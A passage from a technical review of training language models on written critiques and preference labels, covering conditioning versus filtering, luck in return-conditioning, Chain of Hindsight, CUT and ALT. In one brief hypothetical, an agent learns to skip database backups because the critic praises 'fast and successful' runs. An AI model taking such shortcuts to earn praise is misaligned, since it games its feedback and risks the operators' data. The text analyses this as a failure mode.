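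Real online rounds differ from this ideal. Luo and colleagues draw the target feedback from a pool of positive critiques, so each round's outputs mix answers to different kinds of praise, and the simple power formula no longer holds. They also take only a few training steps per round. Russo considers the extreme case, in which the trainer keeps only successes and collects new attempts after every step. The update then points in the same direction as REINFORCE's update, where REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

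### Conditioning and filtering

When the critic only marks answers as right or wrong, without error, $p(c^+ \mid x, o)$ is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The formula then removes the wrong answers and scales up the rest equally. If the reference model writes a clumsy correct function nine times as often as an elegant one, the new model does too. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) reaches the same distribution by shrinking the KL penalty towards zero in reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward.

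One round of conditioning therefore has the same ideal result as rejection-sampling fine-tuning that keeps every correct answer. The same holds for graded praise. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) states a standard lemma that if a trainer accepts each sample with a probability that depends exponentially on its reward, the accepted samples follow the solution to the KL-penalised problem exactly. If the reward is the log of the chance of praise, the right acceptance probability is the chance of praise itself. In the example, the trainer can keep the 300 praised answers, discard the other 700 and get the same 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

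In theory, then, the bad outputs contribute nothing to what the model writes after praise. But a real model has limited data and learns about good answers partly from bad ones, so any advantage over filtering, which trains only on the good outputs, has to come from this generalisation. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, compare the two approaches for agents that learn from recorded attempts. Conditioning uses more data than filtering but requires the model to learn a more complicated function. They expect conditioning to do better when poor attempts still contain useful information about the environment. A proof with nine sound steps and one mistake might be useful in this way, but random text would not be.

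Luo and colleagues' training data are a compromise between the two. Their reference model writes eight answers to each prompt. They drop the prompts where all eight are right or all eight are wrong, and take one right and one wrong answer from each of the rest. The derivation assumes plain samples from the reference model, which these are not, and the difference matters if the critic is fallible. Suppose the model solves a problem one time in eight, and the critic praises 80 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Then 53 percent of the praised answers would be right with plain samples, compared with 89 percent with one right and one wrong answer per prompt. So some of the method's accuracy may come from the correctness check that selects the data rather than from the critiques.

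### Answers that the reference model rarely writes

An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, even if the critic would have praised it. No answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of one divided by the average chance of praise, which limits how much a rare answer can gain. In the example, an answer that the model writes once in a million attempts and that always draws praise would rise to about 3.3 in a million.

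If the rare answer is the only one that receives praise, the formula gives it a probability of 1, but the trainer would need about a million samples to find it. With Luo and colleagues' eight samples per prompt, a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time fails all eight attempts in 92 percent of cases, and the prompt drops out of the training data.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, and researchers disagree about how strict it is. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the reasoning paths of models trained with automatically checked rewards were all present in their base models, and that the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell during training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a counterexample, a model that solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 attempts but could solve all of them after reinforcement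 learning in several stages.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation for such differences. Qu trained three small models on two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then had no effect on two of the models. The third, Gemma-3-1B, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning, and it improved from 0 to 48 percent. After supervised training on 100 combined examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6 percent of the test problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 percent. Although these models had the component skills, they needed at least a few complete successes to learn from.

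Luo and colleagues argue that critiques in words could get around this limit. They compare this to an image generator that can draw a surfing banana after training on pictures of bananas and pictures of surfers. In the `flatten` example, some answers might receive the critique "correct but hard to read" and others "easy to read but wrong for nested lists". The model could learn what "correct" implies about code from the first group and what "easy to read" implies from the second, then write a function that is both.

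The argument is plausible for answers that are missing from the data but could have been written by the reference model. Suppose one answer in ten is correct, one in ten is readable, and one in a thousand is both. A batch of 500 answers would contain about 50 correct answers and about 50 readable ones, but would have a 61 percent chance of containing none that are both. A model that has learned the effect of each remark could in principle apply both at once. But the derivation doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only critiques that occur in the data for a request. For any other critique, the outcome depends on how the network generalises.

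Image generators do not reliably combine familiar attributes in new ways. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), a model trained on simple shapes with incomplete descriptions tended to replace a new combination with the nearest familiar one, drawing a big red triangle instead of a big blue one. Conditioning on language instead of exact attributes also made new combinations less accurate. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that longer training did not help with unseen combinations and that a better encoding of the request helped only slightly. A language model with the same weakness would respond to "correct and easy to read" with code that has only one of these qualities.

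A direct test would remove every answer that is both correct and readable from the training data and keep those that are only one or the other. The experimenters would sample the reference model many times to see how often it writes correct, readable answers unaided. They would then train one model on the mixed critiques and a control on the same answers with the critiques shuffled, and ask both for correct, readable code. If only the first model succeeded, that would support the argument. Qu's string problems would suit this test well, because a program can check each operation separately and write critiques such as "moved the digit correctly but added the wrong number". Luo and colleagues' experiments can't settle the question, because their data include a correct answer to every prompt.

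Some requests go beyond the training data, such as a request for stronger praise than the critic ever wrote. The denominator in the formula is then zero, so the result is undefined. Evidence from game-playing and robotics models is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer sometimes beat the best recorded score on the Atari game Seaquest when they asked for a higher one. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a simpler network handled excessive requests well when its data were good, but its performance dropped quickly when most recorded attempts were poor.

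An ordinary request can also be out of range in a particular situation. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (2023) gives the example of asking for a 20-point return in the game Pong when the agent has already lost 19 points. Asking for a "correct and clear" answer may be similar when the reference model never solved the problem. That praise appears thousands of times in the training data, but never with an answer to a problem this difficult.

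### When success depends on luck

Suppose a model can choose between a sure payment of 50 and a bet that pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Its training data contain both choices equally often. If the operator asks for 100, the model always bets, because only bets paid 100 in the data. It then earns 10 on average, while the choices in the data earned 30 on average.

This is consistent with the earlier result that conditioning never lowers the success rate, because the chance of receiving 100 rose from 5 to 10 percent. But the operator asked for a high outcome when they wanted a high average. Russo describes a way to align the two by labelling attempts as successes at random, with a probability proportional to the payment. A payment of 50 then counts as a success half the time, and a payment of 100 always does. After conditioning on success, the agent takes the sure payment five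 times in six and earns about 43 on average.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove when asking for a return will work. Their theorem has three conditions. At least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded attempts from each starting point must have achieved the requested return. At each step, the outcome of an action may differ from its usual outcome with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. The operator must also subtract each reward from the request as it arrives, as with the Decision Transformer. For an attempt of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem then gives

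$$\text{requested return} - \text{expected return} \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

With no randomness, $\epsilon$ is zero and the agent gets what the operator asked for. In the bet, counting 100 as a reward of 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the bound is 2.2. The shortfall can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and the actual shortfall is 0.9. Rare successes are therefore a problem when chance is involved, because a large share of them may be lucky. They can also be a problem without chance, as in a fully predictable environment constructed by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, where learning the right first action takes about $10^{H/2}$ recorded attempts, or ten billion for an attempt of 20 steps.

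More data won't correct the preference for lucky actions. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trained a Decision Transformer on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. It won less than 60 percent of its games at best, and training on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5 percent of them did not help. They prove that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if the goal is independent of chance events. That is, knowing that an attempt reached the goal must reveal nothing about the random events beyond what the earlier states and actions already show.

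Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each attempt with an average over similar attempts. A network first sorts the attempts into groups. Its training rewards groupings that help predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help predict the environment's random responses. A second network estimates the average return of each group, and the agent then trains with this average as its condition. In the betting example, the bets would form one group averaging 10 and the sure payments another averaging 50. No example would be labelled 100 any more, and a request for 50 would produce the sure payment.

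ESPER won 81 percent of the games of 2048. In a separate gambling task, it averaged 1.0, the best possible average, while the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. However, ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and with how the attempts are grouped. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a reinforcement learning method that estimates what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same random conditions, and uses this estimate as the baseline for judging the action.

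A single text answer avoids most of these problems. Each token is added to the text, so nothing random happens between the first token and the last. If the answer is graded with fixed tests, a function that passed once will pass again. A critic whose opinions vary can reintroduce luck. Suppose one reader in ten calls a joke "brilliant" and the others find it offensive, while every reader calls a second joke "good". A request for "brilliant" produces the first joke, for the same reason that a request for 100 produces the bet.

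An answer can also be correct by luck when the model hasn't learned the fact. A guess at the year of a treaty may occasionally be labeled "correct", but "I'm not sure" never will be. A model trained on many such questions would probably guess more often on new ones when conditioned on "correct".

Agents that use tools are more exposed to chance than models writing a single answer, because websites change, servers fail and people respond in different ways. An agent that only edits files and runs predictable tests is an exception. Suppose an agent updates a database without making a backup, and nine times in ten nothing goes wrong. The critic calls those runs "fast and successful", but never uses the phrase when the agent took the time to make a backup. Asking for "fast and successful" output then selects for skipping the backup.

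*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning for language-model agents, where an action tried only once may get credit for a success it did not cause. This becomes more likely as the agent improves, because it often recovers from bad actions. The paper's estimate of the chance of such a lucky success rose from 12.5 percent at the start of training to 88 percent after 150 training steps. Its method gives less credit to actions with few trials. Written critiques offer another remedy, since a critic who sees the agent's actions can write "skipped the backup" even when the update succeeded. Conditioning on a judgement of the decision instead of the result would remove much of the effect of luck.

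## Chain of Hindsight: good and bad outputs in one sequence

The derivation in the previous section treats each output separately, with its own critique, but a person who prefers one answer to another has compared the two. Chain of Hindsight puts both answers in one training sequence, so the model can condition on the first while it learns to generate the second. Liu and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to identify and correct errors, which training on good answers alone might not.

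### Building the sequence

The method starts from existing human comparisons of two outputs. For each comparison, the software picks a template at random and fills in the outputs. One template reads "A bad answer is", followed by the losing output, then "a good answer is" and the winning one. Others put the better output first, with labels such as "A good summary" and "a worse summary". In the `flatten` example, one sequence would contain the request, a "bad" label, the function that removes only one layer of nesting, a "good" label and the correct function.

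Nobody writes a critique. The label depends only on which output won, so the judge contributes one bit of information per pair, however the template is worded. The wording can also be wrong. One template introduces the winner with "You are a helpful assistant" and the loser with "you are an unhelpful assistant". If a labeller preferred a polite refusal to detailed instructions for something dangerous, this template would label the refusal helpful and the instructions unhelpful.

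Two answers to the same request are often similar. The two `flatten` functions share their first three lines, so a model that can see the poor one can predict those lines of the good one by copying them. To keep the model from copying instead of learning the task, Liu and colleagues hide a random 0 to 5 percent of the past tokens during training. The model can't read a hidden token, though it can still read one that is only masked in the loss. Since at least 95 percent of the earlier answer stays visible, most copying is still possible. The paper has no experiment without the hiding, so we don't know how much it helps.

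Training on a narrow set of summaries and dialogues can also damage a model's general abilities. To guard against this, the total loss includes a pretraining regulariser, which is the next-token loss on ordinary pretraining text. Liu and colleagues added the same regulariser to the methods they compared with their own. The regulariser seems to have worked, or at least the training did little harm. On 22 standard language tests with one worked example each, the average score was 42.5 percent for the original GPT-J, 42.5 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 43.1 after Chain of Hindsight.

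At test time, the prompt contains the user's request followed by "Good" or a similar phrase, but no bad answer. The model then writes one answer.

### Which outputs count in the loss

The paper describes the loss in two incompatible ways. It first says that the model learns to predict every token outside the feedback, which would include both outputs. (Taken literally, the formula would also include the request, although the text limits the loss to model-generated tokens.) Later it says that the loss is an average over the last output in the sequence.

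| Part of the sequence | Counts if both outputs carry loss | Counts if only the last output carries loss |
|---|---|---|
| Request for `flatten` | no | no |
| "A bad answer is" | no | no |
| Poor function | yes | no |
| "a good answer is" | no | no |
| Correct function | yes | yes |

The difference matters because of what happens at test time. Write $o^-$ for the worse output, $o^+$ for the better one, and $b$ and $g$ for the labels "bad" and "good". If both outputs carry loss, a sequence with the better output first trains the model to increase

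$$\log \pi(o^+ \mid x, g) + \log \pi(o^- \mid x, g, o^+, b)$$

The first term trains the model on exactly the task it faces at test time, writing a good answer given only the request and the label. If the loss is computed only on the last output, this term disappears. The model would then learn to write good answers only after reading bad ones, and the prompts at test time would be unfamiliar.

The documentation for Liu and colleagues' released code supports the first reading. It describes a variant that trains on one output at a time as "not predicting sequence of outputs", which implies that the standard method does predict both. It also lists four kinds of sequence in the default training data: a good output alone, a bad output alone, a good output followed by a bad one, and a bad output followed by a good one. The released version of Chain of Hindsight therefore includes ordinary single-label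 conditioning, which trains the model directly on the test-time task regardless of how the loss works on pairs.

### How people rated the results

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and OPT models on a combination of three public datasets: 19,578 comparisons of answers to questions from WebGPT, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, and comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The outputs in these datasets came from other models, so a model trained on them may improve just by imitating outputs better than its own. Comparing Chain of Hindsight with other fine-tuning methods is therefore more useful than comparing it with the original model.

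There were four such methods. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning used the good outputs. A second version, called unlikelihood training, also lowered the probability of the bad outputs. Single-label conditioning put a label before each output, as in the earlier sections. The fourth method was RLHF with PPO.

In the main test, 75 hired labellers compared pairs of outputs and could declare a tie. They judged summaries of posts from the TL;DR dataset on accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average percentages.

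| Compared with | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight wins | Summaries: other wins | Dialogues: Chain of Hindsight wins | Dialogues: other wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 15.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuning with unlikelihood | 61.7 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 13.9 |
| Single-label conditioning | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

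Chain of Hindsight came out ahead in every comparison. Excluding ties, it beat RLHF about 60 percent of the time on summaries and 61 percent on dialogues. Its lead over RLHF on summaries was largest for coverage (49.2 to 28.9 percent) and smallest for accuracy (38.7 to 31.8 percent). The coverage lead may partly reflect length, since longer summaries usually cover more, but the paper does not compare lengths. On dialogues, most of the lead came from harmlessness.

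The results also raise some doubt about the RLHF baseline. On summaries, Chain of Hindsight beat RLHF by 14.5 points and single-label conditioning by 12.7, which suggests the labellers thought RLHF was no better than single-label conditioning, a much simpler method. Liu and colleagues say they tuned PPO to get the best possible results, but they don't report the number of comparisons or any error bars.

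The dialogue test was somewhat artificial. Liu and colleagues took existing dialogues that people had rated well and replaced each of the assistant's replies with one from the model under test, rather than having the labellers chat with the models. The user's next message was therefore still a response to the original reply.

Chain of Hindsight also had the highest scores in automatic tests of summarization and dialogue. The summarization test used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The dialogue test measured how accurately a model could classify which of two dialogues people had preferred. That test suits a method that trains on labelled pairs, and a model that recognises the better of two dialogues doesn't necessarily write good ones.

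On the summary benchmark, small models trained with Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than those trained with plain supervised fine-tuning, while larger ones did better. This is consistent with Brandfonbrener and colleagues' argument that conditioning requires a model to learn a more complicated function than filtering does. A small model may not have the capacity to learn both good and bad writing and keep the two apart.

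### Whether the wording helped

Liu and colleagues present language as one of the method's advantages, and tested this by training a version with only the binary labels "good" and "bad". The labellers compared its summaries with those of the full version, which also used the longer templates. According to the table in the paper, the full version won 15.1 percent of the comparisons, the binary version won 10.6 percent, and 74.3 percent were ties. The text gives 14.1 and 11.6 percent instead. Both pairs add up to 100 with the ties, so the correct pair can't be identified from the totals.

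The effect is small in either case. With so many ties, a 4.5-point lead would need about 490 independent comparisons to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and a 2.5-point lead about 1,580. The binary version also beat RLHF on summaries, 42.4 to 32.1, so most of the advantage over RLHF remained without the longer phrases. In March 2023, Liu and colleagues noted in the code's documentation that they had simplified the templates and that performance was similar.

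This experiment could not have shown that critiques help, because "a good summary" and "good" both indicate only that an output won its comparison. The longer templates might make the labels easier for a pretrained model to understand, or keep it from depending on one word.

### What the model keeps when the bad answer is gone

The central claim is that seeing both outputs teaches the model the difference between them. To see what this could mean at test time, suppose that training is perfect and that both outputs in each pair are independent samples from the same reference model. Let $w(o)$ be the chance that output $o$ wins against another sample. Exactly one output wins each comparison, so the average of $w$ is one half, and the formula from the previous section becomes

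$$p(o \mid x, g) = 2\, p_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, w(o)$$

If the model can also see the losing output, it has more information, since it knows which answer the new one has to beat:

$$p(o \mid x, b, o^-, g) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, \Pr(o \text{ beats } o^-)$$

In the earlier example, the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose that judges always prefer C to B and B to A, and toss a coin when both outputs are the same.

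| Bad answer in the prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| A | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With B in the prompt as the bad answer, the model writes C, the best answer, 40 percent of the time. With no bad answer in the prompt, it writes C 19 percent of the time, the same rate as a perfectly trained model that learned from the same comparisons one output at a time. In theory, training on both outputs in one sequence improves the answer only when the prompt includes a bad answer, and a fairly good "bad" answer helps more than a poor one.

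The formula also shows a weakness of using comparisons as labels. Since $w(o)$ can't be more than 1, one round of training can at most double the probability of any output. The increase could be larger if fewer outputs were labeled "good". The label only means "better than the other one", and many outputs that receive it are mediocre.

Real training is not perfect, so pairs could still help in practice. When the poor `flatten` function is in the sequence, the model can predict the first three lines of the correct one almost perfectly by copying. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from where the two functions diverge onward. The pair therefore focuses training on that difference, which could teach the model about nested lists more efficiently than two separate examples.

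But the model can also reduce the loss at the fork by learning that the second answer usually differs from the first, which requires no knowledge of nested lists. Suppose the reference model gives `if` a probability of 0.2 at the fork, and training raises this to 0.95 when the poor function is in the sequence. If the model has only learned to write something different, the probability will return to about 0.2 when the poor function is removed. Reversing the order of the outputs doesn't prevent this, because writing something different reduces the loss in either order.

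The best evidence that something learned from pairs carries over to prompts without a bad answer is that Chain of Hindsight beat single-label conditioning by 42.3 to 29.6 on summaries generated from such prompts. However, the two methods may have differed in how much they trained on each output. In the released code's default data, every output can appear three times, once alone and twice in pairs, while single-label data contain it once. Liu and colleagues tuned the baselines but do not say whether they matched the amount of training. A fairer control would pair each good output with a bad answer to an unrelated request, keeping the labels, outputs and amount of text the same. If training on pairs that share a request still led to better answers after "Good" alone, we could be more confident that pairing good and bad answers to the same request was responsible.

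The evidence is clearer when an earlier answer is present. Liu and colleagues also asked the model for a summary, then for a better one with the first still in the conversation, and then for another improvement. ROUGE scores improved on the second and third attempts with Chain of Hindsight but not with RLHF. This task closely resembles the training sequences, but it tests revision, where each improvement requires another generation. It doesn't measure how much better the first attempt has become.

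Sequences with several outputs are also longer, so training on them takes more compute, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If the benefit comes mainly from extra training on each output, single-label conditioning with more passes over the data would be simpler.

### A later comparison and a targeted penalty

In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of training on written judgements. One baseline is called "Hindsight", a family in which they place both Chain of Hindsight and Hindsight Instruction Relabeling. But their baseline puts one written judgement before one output, with no second output to compare, so its results are evidence about conditioning on critiques in general, not about Chain of Hindsight's pairs.

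They trained LLaMA2-13b, a base model with 13 billion parameters, and its chat version, which already followed instructions well. The first two columns below show how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval. The last two show ROUGE scores on a summarisation task, for which they used different training data.

| Training | AlpacaEval, base | AlpacaEval, chat | Summaries, base | Summaries, chat |
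|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 81.09 | 10.87 | 23.44 |
| Predicting the judgement after the output | 7.11 | 33.21 | 38.51 | 38.46 |
| "Hindsight" | 10.22 | 36.67 | 35.29 | 37.46 |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | 4.01 | 79.31 | 25.44 | 34.66 |
| Contrastive unlikelihood training | 61.06 | 90.73 | 39.89 | 40.12 |

The "Hindsight" baseline did badly on AlpacaEval. It raised the base model only to 10.22 percent and reduced the chat model from 81.09 to 36.67 percent. Xu and colleagues attribute such failures to training on unsatisfactory outputs, which makes the model more likely to write them. This explanation is plausible, but the data were also unusually unsuited to the method. The 1,317 training examples for AlpacaEval contained no satisfactory answers, so the model had no examples of what follows praise.

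The baseline did much better on the summarisation data, which included satisfactory outputs. It raised the base model's score from 10.87 to 35.29 and the chat model's from 23.44 to 37.46. These scores were 4.6 and 2.7 points below the best method's. So the AlpacaEval result is better evidence that conditioning needs good examples than that it fails even with them.

The best method, contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT), uses a critique to find the faulty parts of an output. It reads each flawed output $y$ twice, once after the true negative judgement $j^-$ and once after false praise $j^+$. It then marks a token as inappropriate if the true judgement makes it sufficiently more likely:

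$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^-) > \lambda\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^+)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how readily the method marks tokens. At the fork in the poor `flatten` function, for example, `out` might have a probability of 0.9 after the complaint about nesting and 0.3 after praise. With $\lambda = 1.2$, CUT would mark it, since 0.9 is more than 0.36. The word `def` at the start might have a probability of 0.99 in both cases, so CUT would leave it alone.

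Unmarked tokens get the ordinary supervised loss. For each marked token, the model pays a penalty:

$$-\alpha\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^-)^{\gamma} \log\big(1 - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big)$$

$\alpha$ and $\gamma$ control the weight of the penalty, which is larger for tokens that fit the negative judgement well. At a weight of 1, the penalty for `out` is 1.61 when the model gives it a probability of 0.8, and 0.22 when the probability falls to 0.2. The model can therefore learn from the correct lines of a poor answer without learning the mistake. A second part of the loss trains the model to produce satisfactory outputs from the request alone and flawed ones from the request and the judgement.

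CUT also avoids Chain of Hindsight's need for praise in the user's prompt, because the penalty applies to what the model would write from the request alone. The critique affects training but is not part of the input afterwards.

Removing the first part of the method's loss, which contains the penalty, lowered the chat model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 52.58 to 39.01 percent. This matches the "Hindsight" baseline exactly, as expected, because in a dataset with no satisfactory answers the remaining loss only conditions on the judgement. When Xu and colleagues instead penalised every token of the flawed outputs, training did not converge. Most of a bad answer is usually fine, so penalising all of it also discourages ordinary language. This may explain why unlikelihood training did so badly in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where it lost to Chain of Hindsight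 by more than the original model did.

Xu and colleagues also ran CUT in online rounds. In each round, GPT-4 wrote judgements of the chat model's answers to 1,000 new instructions. The AlpacaEval score rose from 81.09 to 89.75 percent after one round and 91.68 after four, then fell to 90.68 after the fifth. Training on the 1,317 existing examples scored 90.73, slightly higher than the first online round, although Xu and colleagues write that the first round did better. Four rounds of new judgements therefore scored about one point higher than the existing examples.

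Xu and colleagues then compared CUT with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. With answers to 1,000 instructions as training data, CUT scored 37.54 and 23.04 points higher on AlpacaEval for the two starting models. They caution that differences in data format and quality make a fair comparison difficult. CUT performed worse with the dataset's original judgements, which mostly praised the answers, so GPT-4 wrote new judgements of the same answers that focused more on their faults.

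## Conditioning on critiques written in free text

Chain of Hindsight's phrases indicated only which output had won a comparison. Two later methods tried text about the particular output instead. Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced the first, ALT (alignment with textual feedback), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*. It worked with short fixed labels but not with free text. A year later, Luo and colleagues got free-text critiques to work on mathematics problems, using a newer critic that had access to the right answers.

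### Words instead of tokens

In each round of ALT, the model generates several outputs for each prompt, a feedback provider attaches a short text to each output, and the model trains to produce each output given the prompt and the feedback on it. In the first round, the model generates outputs from the prompt alone. From the second round on, it is also given the target feedback, such as "nontoxic", and the same text goes before the prompt at test time.

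The loss for an output $y$ with prompt $x$ and feedback $f$ has three terms:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, f) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f)\big) - \alpha\, H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f)\big)$$

ALT supplements the ordinary supervised loss with a penalty for drift from the reference model $p_0$, as in Quark, and a reward for high entropy $H$, as in HIR. Lloret and colleagues needed the drift penalty only when training a model to avoid toxic text, where it stopped the model from reaching low toxicity by writing gibberish. They dropped it for summaries and dialogue, where training began from a model that could already do the task.

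They tried three kinds of feedback. For the first, they scored the outputs with a reward model, sorted them into fifths by score, and gave each fifth a phrase, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic" or from "Horrible" to "Excellent". For the second, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose one of four fixed phrases. For the third, it wrote its own comment.

The first kind is nearly the same as Quark, with words in place of Quark's special tokens. A new token has no meaning for the model until it is trained on it, whereas pretraining has already given words like "very toxic" some meaning. On the toxicity test, which takes the worst of 25 continuations of each prompt, Quark averaged 0.148 and ALT 0.082. This gap may overstate the benefit of words, because Lloret and colleagues trained ALT against the same 2023 version of the toxicity classifier that they used for testing, but took Quark's model from the original 2022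 work, which had trained it against an earlier version. Their claim of a 62 percent reduction compared with PPO is weaker still, because PPO's score of 0.218 came from the older classifier, and re-scoring alone lowered Quark's result from 0.196 to 0.148.

The summarisation test is a better comparison, since Lloret and colleagues trained their own version of Quark for it. They started from GPT-J, already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. In each round the model wrote 96 summaries of each of 2,048 posts, and the software ranked each post's 96 summaries and trained on two from each fifth. "Excellent" therefore meant the top fifth of the model's own summaries of that post. Lloret and colleagues found it crucial to rank within each post instead of across all posts. This shouldn't matter in theory, because exact conditioning corrects for some posts drawing more praise than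 others. But in practice, a ranking across all posts could label nearly every summary of an easy post "Excellent", leaving few summaries of that post with other labels to compare them with.

| Model | Reward model score | GPT-4's preference over PPO | Average length | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.89 | – | 31 | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | – | 68 | 116,000 |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% | 49 | 19,000 |
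| ALT, labels from the reward model | 3.58 | 50% | 46 | 19,000 |
| ALT, free-text comments | 2.82 | 33% | 33 | 12,000 |

With fixed labels, ALT tied with PPO in GPT-4's evaluation, using about a sixth as many prompts and writing shorter summaries. However, it needed many summaries of each post. Over ten rounds, the model wrote and the reward model scored almost two million summaries, of which about 200,000 were used for training, so the method may not save computation.

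The dialogue experiment best isolates the effect of wording. GPT-3.5-Turbo sorted answers into four categories, such as "Harmless and very helpful" and "Harmless and not helpful". One model was trained with these phrases as conditions, and another with the same judgements in SteerLM's numerical format, where "Harmless and very helpful" became "harmful:0,helpful:2". With the phrases, answers in the best category rose by 49 percent and harmful answers fell by half. With the numbers, the model became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer or changing the subject. Both models received the same information, so the words themselves seem to have helped. This is stronger evidence for the value of language than Chain of Hindsight's test of its templates, in which both versions used words.

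### Why ALT's free-text comments failed

For the third kind of feedback, GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced the reward model on the summarisation task. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 3 and a free-text sentence of at most ten words on accuracy, coverage and coherence. A typical comment was "Lacks coverage and context, but accurately captures the main issue." Comments with a score of 3 went into a pool of target feedback for the next round.

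After six rounds the summaries had changed noticeably but were no better. The reward model scored them 2.82, compared with 2.89 before training, and GPT-4 preferred them to the original model's summaries 51 percent of the time. Lloret and colleagues suspect that the critic was unreliable, since they saw it give contradictory comments on the same summary.

Inconsistency on this scale would be enough to explain the failure. Suppose half of the model's summaries are good, and a critic praises 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the poor ones. A model that conditions perfectly on praise would then produce good summaries 90 percent of the time. If the critic instead praises 55 percent of the good ones and 45 percent of the poor ones, that figure falls to 55 percent, and more training data would not raise it.

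But there are at least two other possible explanations. In the successful run, the reward model supplied both the labels and the test score, while the free-text model learned GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences and was then scored by a different model. This mismatch can't fully explain the result unless GPT-4 also disagreed with GPT-3.5-Turbo, because GPT-4's evaluation showed no improvement either. The variety of the comments may also have been a problem. The label "Excellent" is worded identically in the fifth of the training examples it marks. The free-text pool contained praise such as "Accurate, concise, and well-structured summary" and "Good coherence and coverage, accurate reflection of the main points", and the model had to learn that these mean nearly the same thing. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, may not have learned this well.

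A simple experiment could separate these explanations, because every comment came with a score. The experimenters could train a second model on the same summaries, replacing each comment with a fixed word for its score, such as "Excellent" for a 3. If this model improved, GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements were good enough and the free wording caused the failure. If it also failed, the judgements themselves would be the more likely cause. An even easier test would be to ask GPT-3.5-Turbo for several comments on each summary and count how often the verdict changes.

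### Training the feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues call their model a feedback-conditional policy (FCP). They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on Big-Math, a set of 251,000 mathematics problems. For general reasoning, they trained a separate version on WebInstruct, which has questions from many subjects. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the critiques.

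The critic's prompt contained the question, the model's answer and the correct final answer. The critic had to write a casual remark a user might make, a professional reviewer's assessment and a score from 0 to 10. The reviewer had to judge correctness by comparing the final answers, and to comment on rigour, completeness and clarity. But the prompt restricted the reviewer's summary to adjectives and adverbs and forbade any mention of where the answer went wrong. One critique reads "Correct final result but unclear and incomplete reasoning; concise yet insufficiently rigorous." The complaint about the poor `flatten` function, "removes only one layer of nesting", would have broken these rules.

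These critiques are therefore less detailed than the phrase "verbal feedback" suggests. They are similar in length and vocabulary to the comments that failed in ALT. However, GPT-5-nano could check the final answer against the correct one, so its verdict on correctness was probably much more consistent.

The first stage of training is offline and uses a fixed dataset. GPT-5-nano critiques one right and one wrong answer to each problem that the base model solves only some of the time. The model then makes one pass through the data, learning to produce each answer given its critique. Luo and colleagues also use the critic's scores to collect a pool of positive critiques to use as target feedback.

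The second stage consists of online rounds:

1. The software takes 2,048 problems and draws target feedback for each from the pool.
2. The current model writes four answers to each problem under that feedback.
3. GPT-5-nano critiques each of the 8,192 answers.
4. The model trains on each answer with its new critique as the condition, in four updates, and the next round begins.

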